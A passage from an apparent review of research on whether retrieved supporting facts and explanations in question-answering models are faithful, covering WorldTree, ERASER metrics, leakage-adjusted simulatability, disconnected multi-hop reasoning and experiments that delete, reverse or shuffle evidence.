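The same method brought no significant gain on three datasets of real examples. In e-SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. In TACRED and SemEval, it names the relation between two things in a sentence, such as a person and their spouse. Across nine comparisons with different amounts of training data, the change in accuracy from retrieval ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points. Doubling the TACRED training examples from 5,000 to 10,000, without any explanations, added 1.28 points.

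Hase and Bansal infer six preconditions from the contrast. First, the model must be able to work out something relevant from the input and explanation together that it can't work out as well from the input alone. If the knowledge is already in its weights, the explanation is redundant. The next three concern the explanations. They must be linked to new inputs by something easy to compute, like the index, so that a retriever can find them. They must be relevant to examples other than the one they were written for. The answer predictor must also be able to learn to interpret them. The last two apply when the retriever and answer predictor learn together, because each must already work reasonably well before it can help train the other.

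When the index was removed from the rows, accuracy with a trained retriever fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, which shows how much the link matters. In an experiment more relevant to transparency, Hase and Bansal shortened the explanation to just the two numbers to be counted, which a person would find the clearest explanation possible. Accuracy stayed at about 75%, compared with over 99% under the same conditions when the explanation was the full list, which includes two irrelevant numbers. Nothing in the input indicated to RoBERTa that the two extra numbers at the end of a row were the ones to count. Hase and Bansal warn that people risk anthropomorphising a model when they assume that it interprets an explanation as they do.

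The experiments do not determine which precondition fails on the real datasets, but an example from e-SNLI suggests an answer. One e-SNLI explanation is that not all babies are blonde. RoBERTa probably gains little from this fact, which is useless for sentence pairs about anything else. WorldTree's facts are designed to be more reusable, and they usually share words with the questions they help answer. BERT-base also scored near chance on Challenge questions, which suggests that it lacked some of the scientific knowledge or could not apply it. These differences probably explain most of why retrieval helped on WorldTree and had no effect on e-SNLI.

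### Current models

Hase and Bansal expected models to need fewer retrieved explanations as they store more knowledge in their weights, but to use them more effectively as they get better at interpreting text. Both trends have occurred, and which one dominates depends on the question.

Models can now answer most school science questions from stored knowledge. Even the small open model Gemma-4-E4B gets about nine in ten of ARC's Challenge questions right without supplied facts, so retrieval can add less than ten points. That leaves no room for the fifteen-point gain that BERT-base got from three facts.

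Retrieval still helps a great deal when the question depends on information that the model lacks. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well models judge the confidence a scientific claim deserves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right from its own knowledge and 89.3% when it could search the web. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 45.0% to 88.3%. Flash with search did far better than Pro without it, so access to evidence mattered much more than the difference in ability between the two models. However, a web search may return a page that states the answer outright, in which case the model has to do little more than read it.

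Results on other scientific questions are similar. In *ScIRGen* (2025), four language models answered questions about scientific research better when given the top-ranked passage from a search, and better still when given the top five. *RAISE* (2025) tested a method that retrieves information for each step of a problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method did at least as well as ordinary step-by-step reasoning without retrieval in every scientific field but one. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, likewise describes retrieval as mainly useful for supplying specialised and recent findings that training often misses.

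Irrelevant text can still do harm. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) describes a trial of five Chinese chatbot configurations on 100 questions that require three or six steps of reasoning. Search raised accuracy by about 9.5 points on average. Kimi and Wenxin gained relatively little, because their searches often returned nothing relevant and they then declined to answer questions they could answer correctly without search. BERT could not decline to answer because it always had to choose one of the candidates, but the underlying problem is similar, since both kinds of model give weight to the supplied text when they would do better to rely on their parametric knowledge.

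### What a gain in accuracy shows

When adding facts raises accuracy by ten points, the facts must have contained some signal that the model could use. In the first WorldTree experiment, the added facts must have changed whether BERT-base answered correctly on at least 120 of the roughly 1,240 questions. But the signal might not be the scientific argument that a reader finds in the facts.

How closely a candidate matches its facts is a much cruder signal, but it is a good clue to whether the candidate is correct. In the case-based paper, Valentino and colleagues also answered WorldTree's questions with BM25 alone, adding up the similarity scores of each candidate's three best-matching facts and choosing the candidate with the highest total. This got 45.87% right, more than BERT-base got without facts in their earlier experiment. In the Diff-Explainer experiments, Thayaparan and colleagues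 did the same with sentence vectors and got 50.48%, compared with 45.43% for BERT-base without facts. The method probably works because annotators wrote the store to explain correct answers. BERT does not receive these scores, but it could learn to favour candidates whose words recur in their facts. For the question about the two sticks, that would mean relying on the repetition of "stick" and "rub" without using anything about friction.

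Facts can also raise accuracy when the model trains on them rather than receiving them in the input. Zhou and colleagues trained BERT-base on 9,701 WorldTree facts by hiding part of each fact and having the model judge whether a proposed completion was right. They then fine-tuned it on WorldTree questions. It scored 50.42% on the test questions, compared with 40.34% for a model trained only on the questions. The gain is about as large as the one from three retrieved facts, though it was measured on a different set of test questions. This method gives the user no facts to inspect.

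Many of BERT-base's correct answers may not have depended on the supporting facts. It answered 51.62% of questions correctly with three facts and 41.78% without any. If adding facts never turned a correct answer into a wrong one, about four-fifths of the correct answers a user would see alongside the facts are ones BERT-base also gave without them.

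## How is faithfulness tested?

Accuracy is measured over a whole set of questions, but a user usually wants to know about one answer. If BERT chooses the two sticks and the user is shown the fact that friction raises the temperature of an object, the user needs to know whether that fact affected the choice. Human judgments and gold explanations cannot show whether it did, because both measure plausibility.

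In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the more practical test of whether explanations help people use a system better. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights text as the supposed reason for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

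Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A short explanation of a large network always leaves something out, so any method will misrepresent the network's reasoning on some inputs. Finding such a counterexample is less useful than knowing for which models, tasks or inputs an explanation is faithful enough to rely on.

### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the existing tests to three assumptions, without vouching for any of them.

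The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a test based on this idea, in which researchers train a smaller model to imitate the original and compare which words the method marks as important in each. But models can agree for different reasons. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe two versions of a language model, one edited to give Berlin as the capital of France and the other to give London. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital. They would disagree if asked about Berlin, so they don't strictly refute the assumption, but a user who sees only the answer about Paris cannot tell them apart.

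The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A tester can therefore reword the question slightly and, if the answer stays the same, check whether the explanation does too. This test can also mislead, because a model can reach the same answer by different reasoning. If it chose the sticks because "warm" is close to "heat", it might use another clue when the tester changes "warm" and still choose the sticks, so a faithful explanation would change and fail the test.

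Tests that delete words or sentences usually depend on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. This assumption fails when facts overlap. If two supplied facts both state that friction produces heat, deleting either one alone may leave the answer unchanged, even though deleting both changes it.

### The same facts under different predictors

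Retrieved facts pass the model assumption's test too easily. Suppose that BERT chooses the sticks because it associates "warm" with "heat", and RoBERTa chooses them by combining the facts about surfaces and friction. The screen shows the same facts in both cases, because the retriever ranked them before either model ran. If R is the retriever, q the question and c the chosen candidate, then:

display = R(q, c)

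Anyone who knows the question and the answer choice can reproduce the displayed facts without access to the answer predictor, so those facts cannot be used to determine how either model reasoned, even if they happen to match the reasoning of one of them.

Supporting facts are still useful because they limit the new information the model received. Anything BERT used beyond the question, the candidates and the facts must have come from its weights. If a retrieved fact is false, a developer can see that it entered the input. If the answer is an obscure name that appears in a retrieved passage and could not have been in the training data, the passage is almost certainly its source.

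For the question about the sticks, though, the bound rules out very little, because BERT may already link friction with heat. The bound also covers what the model received rather than what it used. It holds only if the screen shows the facts for all four candidates.

The argument about the displayed facts changes if the retriever learns from the answer predictor. Hu, Hong and colleagues (2023) built a Chinese fact-checking system this way in *Read it Twice*. They first trained a BERT-based verifier to label claims as supported, refuted or undecidable from the evidence. They then trained the retriever to prefer sentences that were enough for the verifier to predict the correct label and whose removal made the verifier perform worse. A different verifier would have produced a different retriever, so the retrieved evidence carries some information about the verifier.

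But the training rewarded evidence for the correct label, which the verifier did not always choose. It also pushed the retriever towards sentences that people had marked as evidence. So when the verifier is wrong, its user may see good evidence for the correct label. Hu and colleagues judged the retrieved evidence by comparing it with the human-marked sentences, which again measures plausibility.

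### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common tests remove part of the input and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures of this kind for a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked rationales, the parts of each input that justify the answer. Let x be the full input, r the rationale and j the answer the model originally chose. The model gives j the probability m(x)ⱼ, and x∖r is the input without the rationale. Then:

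comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's own answer, right or wrong, when the rationale is removed. A high score suggests that the model needed the rationale, and a negative score means that the model became more confident without it. Sufficiency is the drop in the same probability when only the rationale is kept, so a low score suggests that the rationale was enough. Neither formula uses the human annotations.

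In an example with invented numbers, BERT gives the sticks a probability of 0.80 with both the question and the facts, 0.72 without the facts, and 0.78 without the question. The candidate answer stays in the input each time because it is what BERT scores. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08, so BERT hardly needs the facts for this answer. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02, so the facts are enough without the question.

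The sufficiency score alone would make these facts look like an excellent explanation. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, warns against relying on sufficiency alone, since evidence that is sufficient but not necessary may be closer to a summary than to a cause of the prediction. In this example, BERT is also almost as confident without the question, as it would be if it only matched words in the candidate with words in the facts.

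The scores also need a baseline, because deleting even random words can lower a probability. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, DeYoung and colleagues compared deleting random words with deleting the words ranked most important by two methods. One used the network's attention weights, which control how much each token contributes when the network combines them. The other was LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple formula to the results. The attention ranking agreed better than LIME's with the words people had marked. But deleting its top words lowered the model's probability by only 0.036 on average, compared with 0.029 for random words and 0.213 for LIME's top words.

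The more plausible ranking was therefore much less faithful by this measure. LIME has an advantage, though, because it finds important words by removing words, as the test does. Researchers still use both LIME and these measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applied them to language models to test how removing some attention layers affects explanations.

The two measures can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved this with a small artificial model that has four input features. With all four, its score is 1. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Now suppose that an explanation may name only two features:

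| Features named | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 are the best pair on sufficiency, while features 3 and 4 are the best on comprehensiveness. Removing feature 1 or 2 alone has the largest effect, yet together they are the worst pair on both measures. This clearly violates the linearity assumption, because the effect of removing a feature depends on which others are present.

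Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither measure is correct in general. A list of facts doesn't specify whether the facts are meant to be necessary for the answer or sufficient for it, so the choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who learns that a displayed fact is false wants to know whether the answer depended on it, which is closer to what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency suits someone who wants to know whether the displayed facts could have produced the answer without the rest of the input.

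### The trouble with deleting things

A BERT model fine-tuned with three facts per candidate has never received an input without facts. If its confidence falls when a tester deletes them, it may have lost useful information, or it may just be reacting to an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in its training.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of this objection. They argue that, for a particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the drop. They worry instead about what determines the output on the altered input. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank. The training data never contained a lone blank, so the model's response to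 one depends largely on its random starting values and training settings. The importance score therefore mostly reflects those factors rather than what the model learned from its data, which is what people expect it to reflect.

One remedy is to delete the supposedly important words from the training data as well and train a new model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that retraining takes a lot of computation, that the deletions can leak the correct answer, and that the test then measures a different model from the one people use. The WorldTree experiments that fine-tuned BERT-base with and without facts also compare two different models, so they cannot show whether the model trained with facts needed them for a given answer.

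The other option is to train the original model to handle missing text. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random and the correct answer unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, they looked for good explanations by trying random sets of words and keeping the best. The resulting comprehensiveness score was 55.8 percentage points for the ordinary models and 31.6 for those trained on the added examples.

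Much of the higher score may have come from the ordinary models' erratic behaviour on strange inputs. But the training could also have changed what the models rely on. It rewards a model for answering correctly when most of the evidence is missing, which may teach it to rely less on the evidence. That would be a problem for a system meant to depend on retrieved facts.

Madsen and colleagues developed the approach further by masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch. They also used a statistical test to check that the masked inputs were no longer unusual for the model. They count an explanation as faithful only if masking the words it ranks highest hurts performance more than masking random words.

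When an input pairs a question with a document, Hase and colleagues remove words only from the document, because the question specifies the task. Applying this rule to supplied facts makes sufficiency useless for the full set, because keeping the question and all the facts leaves the input unchanged and the score is always zero. A tester can still use sufficiency to find out whether a subset, such as two of the five facts, would have been enough.

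Testers can avoid leaving gaps in the text by editing its content. Ye, Nair and Durrett did this with a RoBERTa model trained on HotpotQA in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021). One question depends on whether two films are both documentaries. They changed "documentary" to "romance" for one film, then the other, then both, and the model answered "yes" every time. Each edited passage still reads normally, so the objection about strange inputs is much weaker, although Ye and colleagues admit that one of the invented romances, about smoking, is not very realistic. The drawback is the labour of writing edits that change the right answer and little else.

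### Predicting the model's answer

A different kind of test measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer, a property called simulatability. The observer can be a person or another model, and has to predict the answer the model actually gives, even when it is wrong.

Label leakage makes it easy for an explanation to score highly. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the language model T5 as the observer and found that it could often predict the answer from the explanation alone. It did so for about 85% of human-written explanations on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% on e-SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, but a measure should not reward an explanation just for leaking.

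Their adjusted score, LAS, divides the explanations into a leaking group (k = 1) and a non-leaking group (k = 0), depending on whether the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone:

LASₖ = (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ), over the nₖ answers in group k

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here aᵢ is 1 if the observer predicts answer i correctly from the question and explanation together, and 0 otherwise, while bᵢ records the same for the question alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 850 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 98%, while the other 150 are confusing and lower it from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 22.3 points, but LAS is only 9, the average of +28 and −10, because it gives the two groups equal weight regardless of their size.

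The adjustment can change which explanations score higher. For the commonsense questions, one system chose its answers first and then wrote explanations to fit them. With these explanations, the observer predicted 92.3% of the system's answers, slightly more than the 90.1% it predicted with human explanations of human answers. But the system's LAS was −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations. Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

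The observer is an imperfect substitute for a person. When Hase and colleagues did its task themselves on 600 examples, their results correlated only moderately with T5's on LAS (0.29) and more strongly on leakage (0.53).

Showing an observer only the facts retrieved for the model's chosen answer can reveal that answer. If the facts are about sticks and rubbing, for example, the observer can guess the answer without learning anything about the model. A fairer test would show the facts for all four candidate answers and ask which one the model chose. Even a correct prediction would not prove faithfulness, since the observer and the model could reach the same answer from the same facts in different ways.

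### Do the tests work?

Different tests of faithfulness can disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two faithfulness metrics for written explanations of commonsense answers. On average across four language models, the metrics gave opposite results on 48% of the examples, about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

Faithfulness scores can look even worse when compared with human labels. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined a published collection of language models' written reasoning, with faithfulness scores and human labels. Given one example labelled faithful and one labelled unfaithful, the scores ranked the faithful one higher only 34.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness. If so, the labels may be wrong as well as the scores. *Investigating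 the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats all current metrics as proxies and recommends using several.

Zaman and Srivastava avoided this problem by creating cases where they knew which explanation was faithful. For example, one edited model has Berlin as the capital of France and another has London. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful to the first model but not to the second, so a good metric should score it above the London explanation when applied to the first model. They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two small language models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Choosing between the explanations at random would be right half the time.

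No metric beat chance on every task with both models. The most reliable one, which rewords the written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. Another replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how much this affects the answer. On simple fact-checking questions, it picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% for Gemma. On questions that required several facts, no metric was significantly better than chance.

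The experiment itself may have caused some of these failures. Most of the edits just put the altered fact in the prompt, and on one task, about analogies between cities and countries, Zaman and Srivastava found signs that the edits often had not worked. Metrics that only pass or fail an explanation also scored close to zero, largely because the scoring counts a tie as a failure. The edits for the fact-checking task worked well, though, so the gap between Qwen and Gemma on that task is harder to attribute to failed edits.

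These metrics are for explanations that a model writes, so their failures don't directly apply to tests that delete or edit retrieved facts. For retrieved facts, researchers can also create cases where the correct explanation is known, by training a model on artificial data in which only one clue determines the answer. But Madsen and colleagues note that such results may not hold for other models or for real questions, since earlier studies found that an explanation method's faithfulness varies with the model and the task.

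## Does the model rely on what the facts say?

Supporting facts can raise a model's accuracy even when their meaning has little effect on its answers. The model may respond only to a few words that a fact shares with a candidate answer, or training may go better with longer inputs. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers split, delete, reverse or scramble the facts and check whether the answer changes.

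### Answers from one fact at a time

Most HotpotQA questions are supposed to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi et al. (2020) tested whether models actually combine the two. In their example, a model has to find the country that became independent in the year the Cold War began. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. But if India is the only country in the input with an independence date, the model can choose it without using the first paragraph.

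Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. They count a correct answer as disconnected if the supporting facts can be split into two groups so that, when the model runs once without each group, the more confident output gives the same correct answer. Neither run includes all the facts and nothing passes between the runs, so the model cannot have combined the two groups.

For HotpotQA, the test runs the model twice, each time on nine paragraphs with a different supporting paragraph missing. In the question about Andrew Wood's previous band, a model might find Malfunkshun in the *Return to Olympus* paragraph with the Mother Love Bone paragraph missing. In the other run, it might pick some other band with less confidence. The combined output would then be Malfunkshun, which would count as disconnected.

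Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet-Base, a transformer that accepts longer inputs than BERT. XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9, a score out of 100 for the overlap between the words of the predicted and correct answers. It could get 54.4 of those points from the split inputs, which leaves only 17.5 for combining facts. A much simpler, older type of network scored 60.2 overall but got about as many points as XLNet from combining facts. Most of XLNet's advantage therefore came from doing better with one supporting paragraph at a time.

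The missing paragraphs do not seem to have distorted XLNet's results. Fine-tuning the model on 1% or 5% of the split inputs, to adapt it to them, barely changed the results. Trivedi and colleagues also built a version of XLNet that processes each paragraph separately and so cannot combine them. Its scores on split and complete inputs were nearly identical, as they should be if the test works.

Still, the 54.4 points measure what XLNet could do without combining paragraphs, and it may have combined them for some of those points when it had both. The test also penalises parametric knowledge, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. A model that already links the start of the Cold War with 1947 could use that year to find India even with the first paragraph missing. The remaining 17.5 points do not all reflect sound reasoning, because a model can combine two facts in a way that makes no sense.

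A model's ability to identify the supporting paragraphs isn't good evidence that it combines them. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on split inputs, so it never received both supporting paragraphs at once, yet it identified them with an F1 of 91.2. A system could therefore show a user the right two paragraphs without having connected them.

### Training models to need both facts

A model that connects two facts should respond differently when one is missing, and Trivedi and colleagues base their remedy on this. Their sufficiency test turns each question into three inputs. Two lack a supporting paragraph, and the third has both but lacks a distractor, so all three are the same length. The model has to label each input as sufficient or insufficient and answer the question from the complete one. It gets no credit for the question if any label is wrong.

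Adding the sufficiency test made disconnected reasoning less effective. An XLNet model trained to exploit split inputs scored 59.8 on the original answer task and 40.7 on the version with the test. Crowd workers checked whether other paragraphs could supply the missing information and found that only 2 of 115 could, so nearly all the "insufficient" labels were probably right. But a score of 40.7 means that models could still get many answers through shortcuts.

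*Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) changes the training method instead. For each paragraph, the model runs on three inputs: the original, a version that keeps this paragraph but takes the others from different questions, and a version that keeps the others but corrupts some of this paragraph's words. Training adds up the three outputs, subtracts a learned constant, and compares the result with the correct answer. The two altered inputs are meant to account for whatever the model can do without combining paragraphs, so that the original input has to account for the rest.

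The method affected BERT's choice of evidence much more than its answers. On split inputs, BERT's F1 for identifying supporting sentences fell from 64.1 to 54.6, but its answer F1 fell only from 47.5 to 45.5. Its scores on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The answer score of another model, DFGN, rose on split inputs from 44.5 to 48.3. The training therefore made the selected evidence look more connected, but the answers remained almost as easy to find from one supporting paragraph.

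Newer language models seem to depend more on having both facts. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested five of them with the relevant facts in different positions among 18 documents. Accuracy fell to the level typical of the fact in the less favourable position, which would be unlikely if one fact were usually enough. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did as well with the distractors as without them. Shortcuts remain common when models do not write out the steps, according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning.

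### Deleting the evidence

Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, fine-tuned base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on HotpotQA and on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about short passages. They then deleted all the evidence for an answer. One CoQA story is about Cotton, a kitten who lives in a barn. When asked whether Cotton lived alone, XLNet correctly answered "no", and it gave the same answer after the researchers deleted the sentence about her not being alone.

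For CoQA, they first cut off each story after the evidence, in case a later sentence repeated it. They then deleted the sentences containing the evidence, which made "unknown" the correct answer. The six models still gave exactly the original answer 44% to 58% of the time, compared with 67% to 79% before the deletion.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The models answer most questions by copying words from the passage, so Chaturvedi and colleagues had to put the answer back after deleting the evidence. For example, "Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after work" became "Alan works in an office. park." A model asked where Alan goes after work may pick "park" just because it stands out.

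The results for HotpotQA suggest that this happened. RoBERTa-large gave the original answer 64.5% of the time with the evidence and 70.0% of the time without it. When a language model wrote a full sentence around the leftover answer, the figure fell to 18.4%. BERT-large stayed at about 54% whether the leftover answer stood alone or in a sentence, so its failure is harder to dismiss. The models also had little or no training in answering "unknown", which was correct for 1.26% of CoQA's training questions and none of HotpotQA's. The experiment therefore shows that the models would answer without evidence, but it does not show that they ignored the evidence when they had it.

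Chaturvedi and colleagues then added passages without evidence to the training data, with "unknown" as the correct answer. All six models learned to answer "unknown" at least 93% of the time when the evidence was deleted, and their ordinary accuracy fell by about three points or less. The training also made the start marker's vector, which is BERT's summary of the input, more sensitive to deletions in BERT-base. Before the training, the vectors for a CoQA story with and without the evidence had an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. After the training, the similarity was 0.33.

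But BERT-base had partly learned to recognise the leftover answers. When the leftover answer appeared in a full sentence, BERT-base answered "unknown" to only 45.5% of the CoQA questions, while RoBERTa-large still did so for 93.7%.

### Reversing the evidence

A model can respond to missing evidence without using what the evidence means. To test whether models use the meaning, Chaturvedi and colleagues rewrote passages for 275 CoQA questions and 159 HotpotQA questions so that the correct yes-or-no answer flipped. One question was whether someone had broken into a house. They replaced the evidence that someone had apparently kicked in a door with a statement that the door was open and the killers might have had an invitation.

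The table gives the share of each model's originally correct answers that the model failed to change to the new correct answer, calculated from its accuracy figures.

| Model | CoQA: failed to switch (%) | HotpotQA: failed to switch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 47 | 87 |
| BERT-large | 39 | 86 |
| RoBERTa-base | 42 | 85 |
| RoBERTa-large | 29 | 42 |
| XLNet-base | 39 | 90 |
| XLNet-large | 34 | 60 |
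| text-davinci-003 | 40 | 43 |

The last model is an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, which Chaturvedi and colleagues tested without fine-tuning it.

BERT-base answered both versions of a HotpotQA question correctly only 8.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If BERT-base always answered "yes" or "no", it must have given the same answer to both versions about 90% of the time. Nearly all these questions ask whether two people or things share a trait, such as nationality. BERT-base apparently answered them from the question or from unedited parts of the passage.

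The models usually handled edits that only added or removed a word like "not", which made up about a tenth of the CoQA set. The other edits required the model to recognize that a differently worded passage contradicted the old answer. Training on passages with deleted evidence made no significant difference here, so a model can learn to check that evidence is present without getting better at using its meaning.

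Some of the models had trouble with much simpler text. Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote one-sentence stories such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house" and asked about the colours. BERT-base answered "no" to every question. BERT-large got 95.2% right when the questions had the form "Was the car red?", but only 77.3% when they had the form "Was there a red car?".

Changing the meaning of facts in other formats can also have little effect on accuracy. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied models that receive a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and highlight the links they weighted most as an explanation. The researchers greatly altered the graphs' meaning and structure, yet the models performed about as well as before. A highlighted link is a poor explanation if the model does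 equally well when a false link replaces it.

### Random, shuffled and swapped explanations

Deleting an explanation removes its length along with its content, so some experiments instead replace it with a similar amount of meaningless or mismatched text. In most of these experiments, the explanation is part of the input, as it is for BERT on WorldTree, but in one it is a training target that the model learns to produce.

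*ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) uses explanations as inputs to help a program recognise relations in text, such as whether two people are married. One explanation might be that the two people went on a honeymoon. BERT, already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, turns the input sentence and each explanation into a vector. A small classifier then uses all the vectors. Every example comes with the same explanations, so they cannot leak the answer to a particular example.

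With no explanations, the program's F1 on the marriage task was 52.9. Real explanations raised it to 63.5, and explanations with randomly replaced words raised it to 56.4. A third of the gain did not depend on what the explanations meant, probably because BERT's vector for a nonsense explanation still depends on the input sentence and so gives the classifier extra information about it. On a second task, about chemicals that cause diseases, F1 was 49.7 with no explanations, 49.6 with random ones and 52.4 with real ones, so the gain was smaller but none of it came from extra text alone.

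Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, came closest to testing the WorldTree setup. They used QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions that each come with two facts. The first links the question to an intermediate idea, and the second links that idea to the answer. With three worked examples in the prompt, Meta's LLaMA 2 13B scored 55% without the facts and 90% with them.

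Shuffling the words within each fact hardly affected the scores. When Mehrafarin and colleagues asked the models to restore the original order, LLaMA 2 succeeded only 10% of the time and Google's Flan-T5 21%, which suggests they weren't doing so internally. Removing the answer's words from the facts lowered scores more, by 15 points for LLaMA 2 13B and 34 for the smaller 7B version. This suggests that the models matched words, but it isn't conclusive, because a fact without those words no longer leads to the answer, even for a model that relies on its meaning.

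They then tried Bamboogle, a set of questions that the models could rarely answer without help. Its answers are almost all names, dates and numbers, so a model could respond to a "when" question by looking for a date. LLaMA 2 13B scored 74 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer, and 63 with shuffled facts. To remove the clue, Mehrafarin and colleagues turned the names, dates and numbers into gibberish. Shuffling the facts then lowered LLaMA 2's score from 49 to 10 and Flan-T5's from 97 to 59. Both models could use word order, but they relied on it much less when an easier clue was available.

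Flan-T5's results also contain an example of disconnected reasoning. It scored 94 with both Bamboogle facts but no written deduction in the worked examples, and 95 with only the second fact.

The August 2026 study *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* also put explanations in the input, but attached them to the worked examples in a prompt rather than to the question. It tested GPT-4o-mini and three open models on six tasks. Swapping explanations between examples of the same task lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points on average, depending on who or what wrote the explanations. Using explanations from a different task lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

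Those drops are relative to prompts with explanations selected for high faithfulness scores, not to prompts without explanations. The study's figures allow only a rough comparison with the latter, because the prompts also used different examples. On a sarcasm task, accuracy was about 59% with no explanations, 76% with swapped ones and 82% with matched ones. On e-SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, the corresponding figures with human explanations were 72%, 66% and 76%. Swapped explanations may help with sarcasm because they show the model a format in which it explains its answer, while on e-SNLI they seem to mislead it.

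Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to rate conversations. The training target was either the rating alone or the rating followed by an explanation. The explanation was not in the input when they tested the ratings, so it could help only by changing the model's weights.

Averaged over seven test sets, the squared error in the naturalness ratings was 0.0179 without explanations and 0.0124 with real ones. Random words drawn from the explanations reduced it to 0.0154, nearly half of the full improvement. Random dictionary words reduced it only to 0.0168 and did not help on some test sets. Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words act as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training examples too closely. But words from the explanations also carry information about the task. Drawing them only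 from explanations of the same rating reduced the error slightly further, to 0.0150.

| Experiment | Use of explanations | None | Altered | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues, marriage (F1) | Input | 52.9 | 56.4, random words | 63.5 |
| Murty and colleagues, disease (F1) | Input | 49.7 | 49.6, random words | 52.4 |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues, LLaMA 2 13B on Bamboogle (word overlap) | Input | 6 | 63, shuffled words | 74 |
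| Mehrafarin and colleagues, Flan-T5 on Bamboogle (word overlap) | Input | 22 | 77, shuffled words | 96 |
| Shah and colleagues, naturalness (error, lower is better) | Training target | 0.0179 | 0.0154, words from explanations | 0.0124 |

Real explanations did best in every row, so content matters, but altered ones often kept part of the benefit. How much they kept depends on what the alteration left intact. Replacing the facts with random words preserves only the amount of text. Shuffling the facts preserves every word, including the answer, and can also preserve much of the meaning. A reader could probably reconstruct the fact from "object friction temperature an raises the of", so a high score with shuffled facts does not prove that a model only matches words.

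The regularisation effect in Shah and colleagues' experiment should not be assumed to apply to WorldTree, because producing random words as a target changes what the model learns differently from receiving them as input. Extra input text can also lower scores. BERT scored lower on WorldTree when given the ten facts that BM25 ranked highest for each candidate than when given none.

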